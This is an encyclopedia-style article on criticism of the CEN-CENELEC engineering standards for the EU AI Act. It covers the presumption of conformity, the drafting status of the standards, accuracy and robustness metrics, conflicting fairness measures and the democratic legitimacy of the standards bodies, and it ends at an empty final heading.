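# Criticism of the technical adequacy of the CEN-CENELEC engineering standards for the EU AI Act

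## Which standards are at issue and what legal effect they have

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. Broadly, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes biometric identification, recruitment and credit scoring. The Act sets general requirements for the provider, meaning the company or body that develops such a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It leaves the technical detail to European standards, which a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard, a provider that follows it can rely on a legal presumption that its system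 complies. Critics doubt that the engineering standards, which deal with datasets, bias, accuracy and robustness, are precise enough to justify that presumption.

### General requirements and technical detail

Since the 1980s, the EU legislature has set essential requirements for products, for example that a toy must not choke a small child, and private standards bodies have worked out the dimensions, materials and tests that satisfy them. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, the AI Act works through the same product safety system, now called the New Legislative Framework.

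Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set the essential requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, matter most to engineers. The others cover risk management, technical documentation, logging, transparency and human oversight.

Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a model. For the system's intended purpose, the datasets must be relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also be complete and free of errors, but only "to the best extent possible". The provider must also examine them for biases that could affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take measures against those biases. It may exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct these biases if other data, including synthetic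 and anonymised data, would not suffice. In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks such as the poisoning of training data. Neither Article 15 nor Article 10, which requires sufficiently representative data, sets a numerical threshold. It is left to the standards to specify how representative the data must be, or how accurate a system for sorting job applications must be. Where the standards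 leave this open, the provider has to decide.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request from the European Commission. The Commission issued its first request for the AI Act, M/593, in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. M/613, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), repealed and replaced it to match the final law. Both requests cover the same ten areas, with separate entries for datasets, accuracy and robustness. Bias has no separate entry and is covered through Article 10. M/593 set a deadline of April 2025, and M/613 set a new one of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the decision was issued. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records.

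Under M/613, the standards must specify the essential requirements "with an appropriate level of detail" and, where applicable, include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also take account of the state of the art, by which the Commission means accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research.

The standards are being drafted by JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC established in June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission's published answers on the subject, its officials attend the meetings and look out for quality problems but do not draft.

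A finished draft gets the label prEN and goes to enquiry, where the national standards bodies collect comments and vote. Anyone in a member country may comment, even if they don't belong to the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Reading the draft can cost money, however. DIN, the German standards institute, charged from 105.20 euros for one of the 2026 drafts, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists that draft with a two-month comment period. A formal vote normally follows the enquiry, but JTC 21 may skip it if the enquiry result is positive, under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). When the standard is adopted, its label changes from prEN to EN.

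Adoption alone gives a standard no special effect under the AI Act. The Commission first assesses whether the standard complies with the standardisation request and satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission cites the standard by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Only after citation do high-risk systems that conform to the standard receive a presumption of conformity with the essential requirements under Article 40 of the Act, and only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", in the wording of the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*.

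A sound standard may still cover only part of an article, so every harmonised standard has an annex, Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act. Under M/613, this annex must also name the relevant requirements that the standard omits or covers only in part. A clause that only refers to another standard does not count as covering that standard's subject matter. To find out how far a provider's presumption of conformity extends on the representativeness of training data, for example, one has to read both the annex of the dataset standard and the Commission's citation of it, which may include restrictions. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a cited standard, the Commission can withdraw the citation.

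EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only standard so far to have been both adopted and cited. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation appeared on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. No cited standard yet covers the data requirements of Article 10 or the accuracy and robustness requirements of Article 15.

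### What the presumption changes

Following a harmonised standard remains voluntary even after it is cited. A provider that does not follow one must show in its technical documentation that its methods satisfy the Act, and an authority can reject the argument if it finds it weak. If a provider has followed a cited standard, the burden of proof shifts to public authorities, which then have "to disprove conformity", in the European Commission's words. They can still challenge the system's data, for example, but they would have to show that the data are not sufficiently representative even though the system meets every clause of the standard, and the law sets no numerical threshold for this. A vague clause therefore does more damage in a cited standard than in ordinary technical guidance.

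The presumption also affects who examines a system before it reaches the market. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, with or without standards. Biometrics is the only Annex III category in which notified bodies, the independent assessors that national authorities designate, currently have a role. Under Article 43(1), the provider of a biometric system may assess it internally only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the common specifications described below. A cited standard can therefore allow a company to sell a face recognition system that no outsider has checked. If there is neither a standard nor a specification, or if the provider has applied only part of the standard, a notified body must examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.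 If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, a notified body is required for the restricted part.

A similar condition applies to regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), as amended in July 2026, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If no standard or common specification covers robustness, for example, the manufacturer cannot skip third-party assessment.

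Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies must have refused a request, missed its deadline, or delivered standards that depart from the request or deal insufficiently with fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none likely to appear within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but they are stricter for providers that don't follow them, who must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission has to repeal common specifications once a cited standard covers the same requirements. The missed deadlines already satisfy the first condition. The second is more arguable, because many drafts are now in progress and suitable standards may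 still appear within a reasonable period.

### Who drafts what, and how far they have got

JTC 21 divides the work among several groups. Working Group 3, on engineering aspects, is responsible for the two drafts that correspond to Article 10: prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of datasets, and prEN 18283 on bias. It also works on evaluation methods for particular kinds of system, such as computer vision. Working Group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, covers accuracy and robustness as parts of the prEN 18229 series, "AI trustworthiness framework". The division is not strict, since a call for experts on the EU-funded platform StandICT.eu, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21 prEN AI*, invited specialists in accuracy and robustness to join either group.

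The parts of prEN 18229 have been renumbered, so a 2025 comment on "prEN 18229-2" concerns a different text from the one that now has that number. In November 2025 the series had two parts, with logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1 and accuracy and robustness in Part 2 (Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act*, a factsheet from Luxembourg). By March 2026 there was a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, listed in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Since August 2026 the series has had five parts, one for each subject. Part 2 is now about transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives it that title, but DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still has the old heading "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency.

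The table gives the latest recorded step for each draft. The steps come from DIN's catalogue (for example, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, for the draft on bias) and a commercial catalogue (for example, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*).

| Draft | Subject | Group | Latest recorded step | Catalogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | WG 3 | No published draft as of August 2026 | DIN |
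| prEN 18283 | Bias | WG 3 | Draft dated November 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | WG 4 | Sent to enquiry 28 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | WG 4 | Draft dated January 2027 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | WG 4 | German comment period ended 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | WG 4 | Project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed that month | DIN |
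| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | WG 4 | Project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed that month | DIN |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | WG 5 | Sent to enquiry 7 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |

DIN dates its drafts later than it publishes them (the human oversight draft is dated September 2026 but came out on 7 August), so the bias draft probably went out for comment around October. The work on accuracy and robustness is at an earlier stage. A comment period on the old joint text closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), but its stage code, 20.60, is for working drafts, while enquiry codes begin with 40.

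Working Group 3 has also handled the European versions of several international ISO/IEC documents listed by iTeh Standards: a series on data quality for machine learning, a specification on treating unwanted bias, and a report on ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. These general documents are separate from the drafts in the table, but some of the criticism of "the standards" is about them.

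The European Union has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, citing the delay in standards among other reasons. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. If the other standards take as long, any adopted after August 2027 will come too late for the first date. The Commission's request for the standards, M/613, expires on 28 February 2027. The projects on accuracy and robustness restarted only in August 2026 and are very unlikely to finish by then, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace its request again. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, also asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency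 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Process requirements and performance criteria

Much of the dispute over the drafts is about whether their clauses set process requirements or performance criteria. A process requirement requires the provider to carry out, justify or document an activity, without fixing the result. In an invented example for a system that screens job applications, the provider shall choose accuracy metrics suited to the intended purpose, give reasons for the choice and record the measurements. Two providers could both satisfy this clause with systems of very different quality. A performance criterion fixes a result or test that the system passes or fails. An invented example for the same system is that it shall wrongly reject no more than 2 per cent of qualified applicants in any age group on a specified test set. An assessor can check compliance with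 the first clause by reading a file, but checking the second means running the system or examining test results.

Some clauses fall in between, such as one that specifies exactly how to measure an error rate but sets no maximum. Such a clause makes it possible to compare systems but does not establish which are good enough.

One of M/613's recitals describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", while its annex also permits process-based or methodology-based specifications. On accuracy, the standards must require a process in which providers "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" metrics and levels. The standards must also, "where justified", establish tools and metrics for measuring certain systems against "suitably defined levels", which is much closer to a performance criterion. The European Commission did not specify when this would be justified or who should define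 the levels.

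## The demand for criteria that can be checked

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from researchers who think harmonised standards are the right tool but worry that their clauses will be too loose. Several of them work for the Commission's own science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC). They want the standards to specify how a provider chooses a metric, a test and a threshold, so that someone outside the company can check whether the choice was a good one. They don't ask for a single error rate that every high-risk system must meet.

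### Whose risks the international standards address

In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, JRC researchers Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) compared JTC 21's plans with the Act, which was then still a proposal. They assessed how far the existing international standards under consideration by the committee, and the planned scope of European ones, covered the Act's requirements. The international standards covered them in part, and JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. The researchers also suggested other existing standards that could help and topics to add to the future European ones.

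That result is mild on its own. Their sharper criticism concerned the purpose of the international standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European standards can refer to documents from ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, or adopt them in full. In 2024 ETUC reported a vote to adopt the 5259 series on data in this way.

Soler Garrido and colleagues objected that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, while the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. Suppose a bank's credit model wrongly refuses most applicants from one small group. The bank risks losing some interest and perhaps receiving a few complaints, while the applicants risk losing a home or a business. The bank could carefully assess and fully document either set of risks, but only assessing the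 risks to applicants would give it a strong reason to test the model's error rate for that group.

The following year, Soler Garrido and six co-authors repeated the objection in a JRC policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, and applied it to data. They wrote that existing ISO/IEC work did not tie data quality to the risks that a provider identifies in its risk management. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) made the more basic complaint that it was often unclear what "relevant", "representative", "free of errors" and "complete" meant in practice, and that the 5259 series was still unfinished. The final Act softened the wording, but this did not make the terms any easier to measure.

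### What the Joint Research Centre expects

The 2024 brief came out shortly after the Act's adoption, when the drafting of many of the standards had begun. Its authors name six qualities that the standards should have. They should:

- address the risks to people that the Act is about;
- deal with AI systems and products over their whole lifecycle, and not only with organisations;
- be sufficiently prescriptive and clear;
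- apply across sectors, with additional requirements for a sector or type of system where necessary;
- cover current techniques, including high-risk systems built on general-purpose models;
- fit together, so that the data standard, for instance, takes up the results of risk management.

Prescriptiveness matters most for the presumption of conformity. The JRC authors point out that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support that presumption. They also warn against piling up requirements, especially abstract or open ones. They accept process requirements but ask the drafters to describe "processes, techniques and methods" precisely enough for an assessor to verify them. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) would leave thresholds to sector standards but calls for similar precision in Annex ZA, arguing that a vague mapping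 to the law weakens the presumption and raises the risk of litigation.

On accuracy, the JRC paper concedes that a standard may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to define in full detail how to measure them. The standard should mainly ensure that the metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". It should therefore state which criteria the provider must use to choose metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, and what evidence the provider must keep. Standards for particular types of system, such as computer vision, can add more specific rules.

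Similarly, they want the standard to set out the conditions under which a provider has to test its system for robustness and the criteria for selecting protective measures, though they do not expect a complete catalogue of techniques. For data, they want it to specify the main technical methods behind representativeness, correctness and completeness, and the evidence a provider needs to defend its choice of quality metrics. A provider could still decide, for example, which age groups to compare when it checks a dataset for representativeness, but it would have to show why those groups matter for the system's risks.

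The brief sets out expectations for the standards and does not assess any finished draft. It carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the Commission's. Although it demands precision, it gives no sample criterion that a drafter could copy into a standard, even though the phrase "criteria and priorities" recurs in its passages on data, accuracy and robustness.

### What a robustness test has to specify

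*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) sets out in more detail what a provider would need to know before it could test for robustness. It surveys technical definitions, compares two studies of medical imaging, and examines the Commission's first standardisation request, JTC 21's work programme and an older technical report, but not drafts of the new standards.

A common definition calls a model robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. This is too abstract for a test because it doesn't specify which changes count or how stable the output has to be. A provider must first decide what should remain stable, for example the share of tumours that the system finds. It must then decide which changes in the input, or perturbations, the system has to withstand, such as noise, a different scanner or deliberate manipulation. Only then can it select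 the tests, the metrics and the largest acceptable loss of performance. These decisions depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

The two imaging studies show how different the resulting tests can be. Both used convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image model, to detect disease. In the kidney cancer study, the researchers attacked the model with images manipulated by six methods, at three strengths each, and recorded how often the attacks succeeded. In the tuberculosis study, the researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on other images from the same hospital and on a dataset from the United States. Both groups also measured the change in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one.

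A clause that only required "suitable robustness tests" would allow either procedure for either system. The tuberculosis provider could run the six attacks, document them thoroughly and learn little about whether the model works in another country, which was the main concern in that case. To prevent this, the standard would have to require providers to base their tests on the conditions in which people will use the system.

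The older technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, does not do this. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests can establish. According to the catalogue entry for the European version, CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), the document gives background about existing methods. Tamponi and colleagues call it highly generic. They also mistakenly call it a harmonised standard, although the Commission has never cited it for the AI Act. GuardAI's *Review of EU and international standards* (2026) is more favourable. From the 886 standards it collected, the project picked out this report and its sequel on formal methods as "directly applicable" to assessing neural networks. The two judgements are compatible, because a survey of methods may be very useful to an engineer without giving an assessor criteria for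 deciding when a system has failed.

Tamponi and colleagues concluded that neither the existing nor the planned robustness standards appeared sufficient to meet the Commission's request. They considered a planned Part 3 of the same international series promising but doubted that it would be specific enough. ISO/IEC (2025) has since circulated a draft of Part 3, dated 8 December 2025, which is considerably more specific than they expected. The draft requires the provider to specify and document its robustness objectives and metrics at the start, and to test perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. For each main type of test, the provider must set a threshold beforehand and justify it, and the system counts as robust only if the result stays within that threshold. Once the system is in use, the provider must regularly collect new data and check them against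 the same thresholds.

Suppose the tuberculosis provider decides in advance to accept a fall in AUROC of at most 0.05. If the model scores 0.92 on the Chinese images and 0.85 on the American ones (invented figures), the fall is 0.07 and the model fails. The draft does not set a limit for any use, so the provider still decides how strict the test is. But the provider can no longer choose the limit after seeing the result, and an assessor can check the result against a written limit.

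The draft covers only neural networks. It is also open to the JRC's objection about purpose because it is an international document. The provider must base its thresholds on the task, the domain, the context of use, existing knowledge and good practice. That list doesn't include harm to the people affected, though a provider could consider it as part of the context of use. A European standard that borrowed this procedure would need to add harm to the list.

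Tamponi and colleagues propose supplementing general standards with domain-specific standards that map likely perturbations, and with a repository of methods that the standards bodies would keep current. They criticise the JRC for wanting standards that are both generic and sensitive to context, which they consider hardly feasible. But they somewhat overstate their difference with the JRC. In their account, the JRC allows sector-specific provisions only when "strictly necessary", while the wording in the JRC's brief is "when necessary". Their repository would also be purely informative, so by the JRC's reasoning it could not support a presumption of conformity, and the binding clauses would still have to be in the standards.

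### What an accuracy figure can hide

A high accuracy figure may mean very little, even though accuracy looks easier to define. In an example with invented numbers, a provider tests two systems on 1,000 scans, of which 20 show a disease. System A flags none of the 20, yet it is 98% accurate. System B finds 18 of them but wrongly flags 50 healthy scans, so it is only 94.8% accurate.

| Measure | System A | System B |
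| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased scans found, of 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Healthy scans wrongly flagged, of 980 | 0 | 50 |
| Correct results, of 1,000 | 980 | 948 |
| Accuracy (share of all results that are correct) | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Recall (share of diseased scans found) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of flagged scans that show disease) | Undefined | 26.5% |

System A is useless, yet it has the higher accuracy because 98 per cent of the scans are healthy. If the standard only required the provider to "select an appropriate metric" and record the result, the provider of System A could carry out every required step by selecting accuracy, explaining that it is the most widely used metric, and recording 98 per cent.

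An authority could still object, because System A plainly cannot perform the task for which it was designed. The Commission's standardisation request describes accuracy as the capability to perform that task and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out. But the authority would have to find that argument outside the clause, and if the Commission had cited the standard, the authority would bear the burden of proof. A medical device would normally also go to a notified body, which ought to notice the problem. Rare outcomes distort accuracy in the same way when a system predicts reoffending, but there the provider assesses its own system.

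Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the evaluation of a melanoma detector to analyse the Act's accuracy requirement. They had seen an app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate, but a system that never reported melanoma could score nearly as high. They identified four choices behind any such figure: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. Each choice depends partly on a judgement about which errors are acceptable.

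Choosing a metric already involves such a judgement. Accuracy treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. If one missed disease is as bad as *U* false alarms, System A's errors are equivalent to 20*U* false alarms and System B's to 2*U* + 50. System B is then better whenever *U* is greater than 50/18, or about 2.8. Few doctors would set *U* lower than that, but a provider that reports only accuracy has in effect set it at 1. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a weight of this kind and add that some people reject any trade-off between a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service.

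Combining several metrics in one score can again hide the judgement about which errors matter more. The F-score merges precision and recall, and a parameter called beta determines how much recall counts. System B scores 0.41 with beta at 1 and 0.61 with beta at 2, which favours recall, although its results have not changed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the metrics separately, so that a hospital or an auditor can see which errors a system makes.

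A clause could rule out System A without setting one limit for all systems: *The provider shall report separately the share of diseased cases that the system misses and the share of healthy cases that it wrongly flags. Before testing, the provider shall set a maximum for each share and justify it by the harm that the error does to the people affected. A system that exceeds either maximum does not conform.* System A misses every diseased scan, so it would fail under any maximum for missed cases below 100 per cent. System B misses 10 per cent of diseased scans and wrongly flags 5.1 per cent of healthy ones, so it would pass with maxima of, for example, 20 and 8 per cent.

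A simpler clause could require a system to beat the trivial rule of always giving the most common answer. If the metric remained accuracy, both systems would fail it, since System B's 94.8 per cent is below the 98 per cent that the trivial rule achieves.

The test also needs rules. With only 20 diseased scans, a 95 per cent confidence interval for System B's miss rate runs from about 1 to 32 per cent, well past the maximum of 20 per cent. If the provider tested 100 diseased scans and the system missed 10, the interval would narrow to about 5 to 18 per cent. A standard could require the whole interval to lie below the maximum, and the provider would then have to collect enough diseased scans to meet that requirement.

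The composition of the test set also matters. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe how a developer can balance a test set by sex and by ethnicity and still include too few Black women to notice that the system fails them. If the data include several images of each patient, it may be better to keep all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, because the aim is to predict performance on new patients. These are ordinary good practices, and a standard could require many of them without specifying how accurate a system must be.

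Under the clause above, a provider could set the maximum miss rate at 95 per cent, and a system that found only one of the 20 diseased scans would pass that part of the test. An assessor could challenge the provider's justification, but the clause gives no figure to compare the rate with. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across such different uses. They expect the harmonised standards to focus on procedure and leave the difficult choices to providers, though they knew the accuracy standard only as a project "under drafting".

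One remedy would be to require the provider to compare its system with the procedure it replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show why this helps only in some cases. A melanoma detector that takes over the yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologists who now do them. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, lower performance may be enough. If the use is entirely new, the provider has nothing to compare the system with and must decide directly how much harm is acceptable.

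## The objection that standards cannot settle value judgements

A provider that follows a carefully written clause on miss rates still has to decide how many missed cases are too many. Several legal scholars doubt that an engineering committee has the authority to make that decision, and some doubt that the provider does either. If they are right, more precise drafting would not fix the standards, because setting that limit requires a political or judicial decision. Most of these scholars wrote before the JTC 21 drafts went to enquiry, and discussed the 2021 proposal for the Act, its near-final text or older international standards.

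In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) call such decisions "hard normative questions". Answering one means choosing an interpretation of a contested concept such as equality, or deciding what trade-off between competing interests is acceptable. Almost everyone agrees that a machine should not kill people, but it is much harder to agree on how far a provider must correct existing bias in its training data.

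### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to choose whom to interview. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 in A and 20 in B are qualified. A perfectly accurate system would select every qualified applicant and nobody else. It would treat all qualified people alike, but it would select 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

The employer could instead require equal selection rates. With the same 70 interview places, the system would have to select 35 people from each group. Even if it always chose qualified applicants before unqualified ones within each group, it would reject 15 qualified people in group A and select 15 unqualified people in group B.

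| Measure | Perfect selector: A | Perfect selector: B | Equal rates: A | Equal rates: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |

Better engineering does not remove the conflict. Suppose a system selects a share *t* of qualified applicants and a share *f* of unqualified ones, and both shares are the same in the two groups. If a share *p* of a group is qualified, the group's selection rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). The gap between the two groups is then (*t* − *f*)(0.5 − 0.2), or 0.3(*t* − *f*). It disappears only if *t* equals *f*, so that the system selects unqualified applicants as often as qualified ones. The better the system tells them apart, the wider the gap, up to 30 percentage points for the perfect selector.

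Which measure should be equal depends on things that are not in the test data. If "qualified" means holding a licence that the job requires, there is a strong case for treating all licence holders alike. But if it means resembling people whom past managers rated highly, and those managers favoured group A, the figures of 50 and 20 may result from discrimination, and equal selection rates look more attractive. A standard can require the provider to calculate both measures by a fixed formula, on a large enough sample, and to report both, but it cannot determine on engineering grounds which of them must be equal.

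A well-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending in the United States. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) recount in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that critics accused it of penalising African Americans according to one fairness measure, while it was fair according to another. They also describe a problem in summarising error rates for face recognition. An average over all groups is stable but can hide one group for which the system works badly. Comparing the best and worst groups reveals the disparity, but the result can change completely with a slight change in parameters.

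### Three options for a standards body

Laux and colleagues argue that a standards body would lack democratic legitimacy if it answered such a question itself, because industry has great influence in these bodies and the public hardly takes part. To make up for this, the body would have to consult a wide range of groups, work openly and show that the result served everyone affected. Answering would also be difficult in practice, because a committee that writes for AI systems of all kinds does not know who applies to a particular employer or what the job requires. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI struggled with such choices even though its 52 members had mixed interests and a mandate to discuss ethics. It worked on ethics guidelines for nine months but could not agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI to rule out altogether, and listed "critical concerns" instead.

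The second option is to follow whatever consensus already exists, for example in international law. Laux and colleagues think standards bodies prefer this option, and their main historical evidence is ISO 26000, the international standard on social responsibility. ISO's consumer policy committee wanted a standard that companies could be certified against. A second advisory group, which included labour, environmental and United Nations representatives, recommended only guidance. It told ISO that ISO lacked the "authority or legitimacy to set social obligations" and that this was a task for governments. ISO took the advice, so ISO 26000 contains no requirements, and ISO says that any offer to certify a company against it is a misrepresentation.

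States disagreed even over the guidance, including whether the precautionary principle, which calls for protective action before the science is certain, should depend on cost-effectiveness. Some governments feared that other states would treat their experts' statements as evidence of state practice, which can help create customary international law. Formally independent experts began to follow their governments' positions, and the final text mostly kept to principles that were already well accepted.

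JTC 21 cannot avoid the problem by issuing guidance, because a guidance document cannot support a presumption of conformity. It has to write requirements even where there is little consensus. Laux and colleagues expected these requirements to be vague, and they found signs of such vagueness in five ISO documents on AI. The technical report on bias describes fairness metrics without defining fairness. Another report suggests that a system which automates a human activity should not perform worse than humans, but does not specify whether this refers to speed, accuracy or reliability. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that does allow certification, an organisation must define and document its data quality requirements but can decide their content itself. A certificate could therefore suggest more safety and agreement than there is.

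These documents are good evidence of how ISO avoids difficult choices, but weaker evidence about JTC 21, which works under a Commission request for objectively verifiable criteria.

The third option, which Laux and colleagues favour, is "ethical disclosure by default". The standard would leave the choice of trade-offs and thresholds to others and would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting. Depending on the subject, it could require:

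- tests for bias, and several kinds of fairness measure, for groups and for individuals;
- explanations of the model and of particular outcomes;
- standard descriptions of the data and the model, known as datasheets and model cards;
- impact assessments, for example on privacy or equality;
- a record of the ethical decisions that the provider made and how it made them.

The organisation buying the system, the people affected, civil society groups, courts and regulators could all request this material. In the recruitment example, the provider would have to disclose both measures for both groups, and others would decide which one mattered. Laux and colleagues model the proposal on EU equality law, where courts decide case by case. It goes beyond the reporting duties in the draft Act they examined. Wachter and others had earlier proposed a standard set of statistical evidence for discrimination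 cases, which would make the procedure consistent but leave the judgment to the courts.

### Who makes the rules and who can review them

Ebers's *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence* summarises a research paper on the 2021 proposal and focuses more on the constitutional position of the standards bodies. The proposal did not specify which biases in training data were unlawful, how a provider should reduce them, or how transparent a system had to be. Ho-Dac's *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also found that neither the proposal nor the draft standardisation request explained how the standards should relate to fundamental rights.

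In Ebers's view, private organisations would therefore make rules with nearly the force of law. Member states must accept high-risk systems that conform to a cited standard, and they risk an infringement action if they impose additional national requirements on them. Democratic control is weak because the European Parliament and the member states can object to a standard but have no binding veto. Interest groups can comment but not vote, and they have no active part if CEN and CENELEC adopt an international standard.

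Judicial control is limited too. In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards, but Ebers doubted that it would also rule on their validity. A claimant could challenge only the Commission's decision to cite the standard, and Ebers described the Commission's checks as largely formal. Ebers proposed that the legislature settle the fundamental ethical and legal choices itself and that the standards bodies work out the details for specific applications. Societal groups would get voting rights, rights of appeal and free access to the standards.

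Much of this still applies to the final Act, which kept the same division of labour. The Weizenbaum Institute again warns of "excessive reliance on private governance" in a position paper on the adopted law. The point about formal checks applies less now. The European Commission says that in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed and commented on all the drafts that then existed. But it also says that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows EU law and matches the essential requirements. If the law only asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, many different value judgements could meet those conditions and count as technical content.

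*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ebers's study of the final Act, treats harmonised standards as one of the tools that could improve the Act's application. By then, the criticism of how the EU protects fundamental rights had shifted to the law itself. Risk regulation weighs harms and benefits across society, so it can accept serious harm to a few people, but violating a fundamental right is unlawful even if most people gain. If that is correct, having a more democratic body write the standards would not solve the problem.

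Outsiders have limited means of examining the drafts while they can still be changed. They can comment at enquiry, but JTC 21 shares its minutes and participant lists only with participants, as the European Ombudsman noted when opening an inquiry in September 2025. The inquiry followed a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which wanted the minutes, the working documents and the experts' affiliations made public. The European Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing those affiliations. The Ombudsman's request of 27 November 2026 for more transparency does not itself make any of these papers public.

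### What the drafters said in interviews

Gornet's (2025) doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, combines a quantitative analysis of 436 AI ethics charters, a study of the law, and interviews with the JTC 21 experts who write the standards. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part and were often frustrated. The Ada Lovelace Institute had reported similar barriers when the Act was still a proposal.

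Gornet also reports from her interviews that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists who were under pressure to deliver good standards on time. She concludes that standards bodies avoid hard choices by keeping their documents general, and that the "AI trustworthiness framework" risked largely repeating existing ethical and legal requirements. This evidence from JTC 21 itself supports the prediction of Laux and colleagues. But interviews are better evidence of how experts experienced the drafting than of how precise a clause is, and Gornet last updated the thesis in March 2025, well before the framework was divided into its present five parts. She recommends writing standards for particular uses, where the technology and context are known.

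### How far the objection reaches

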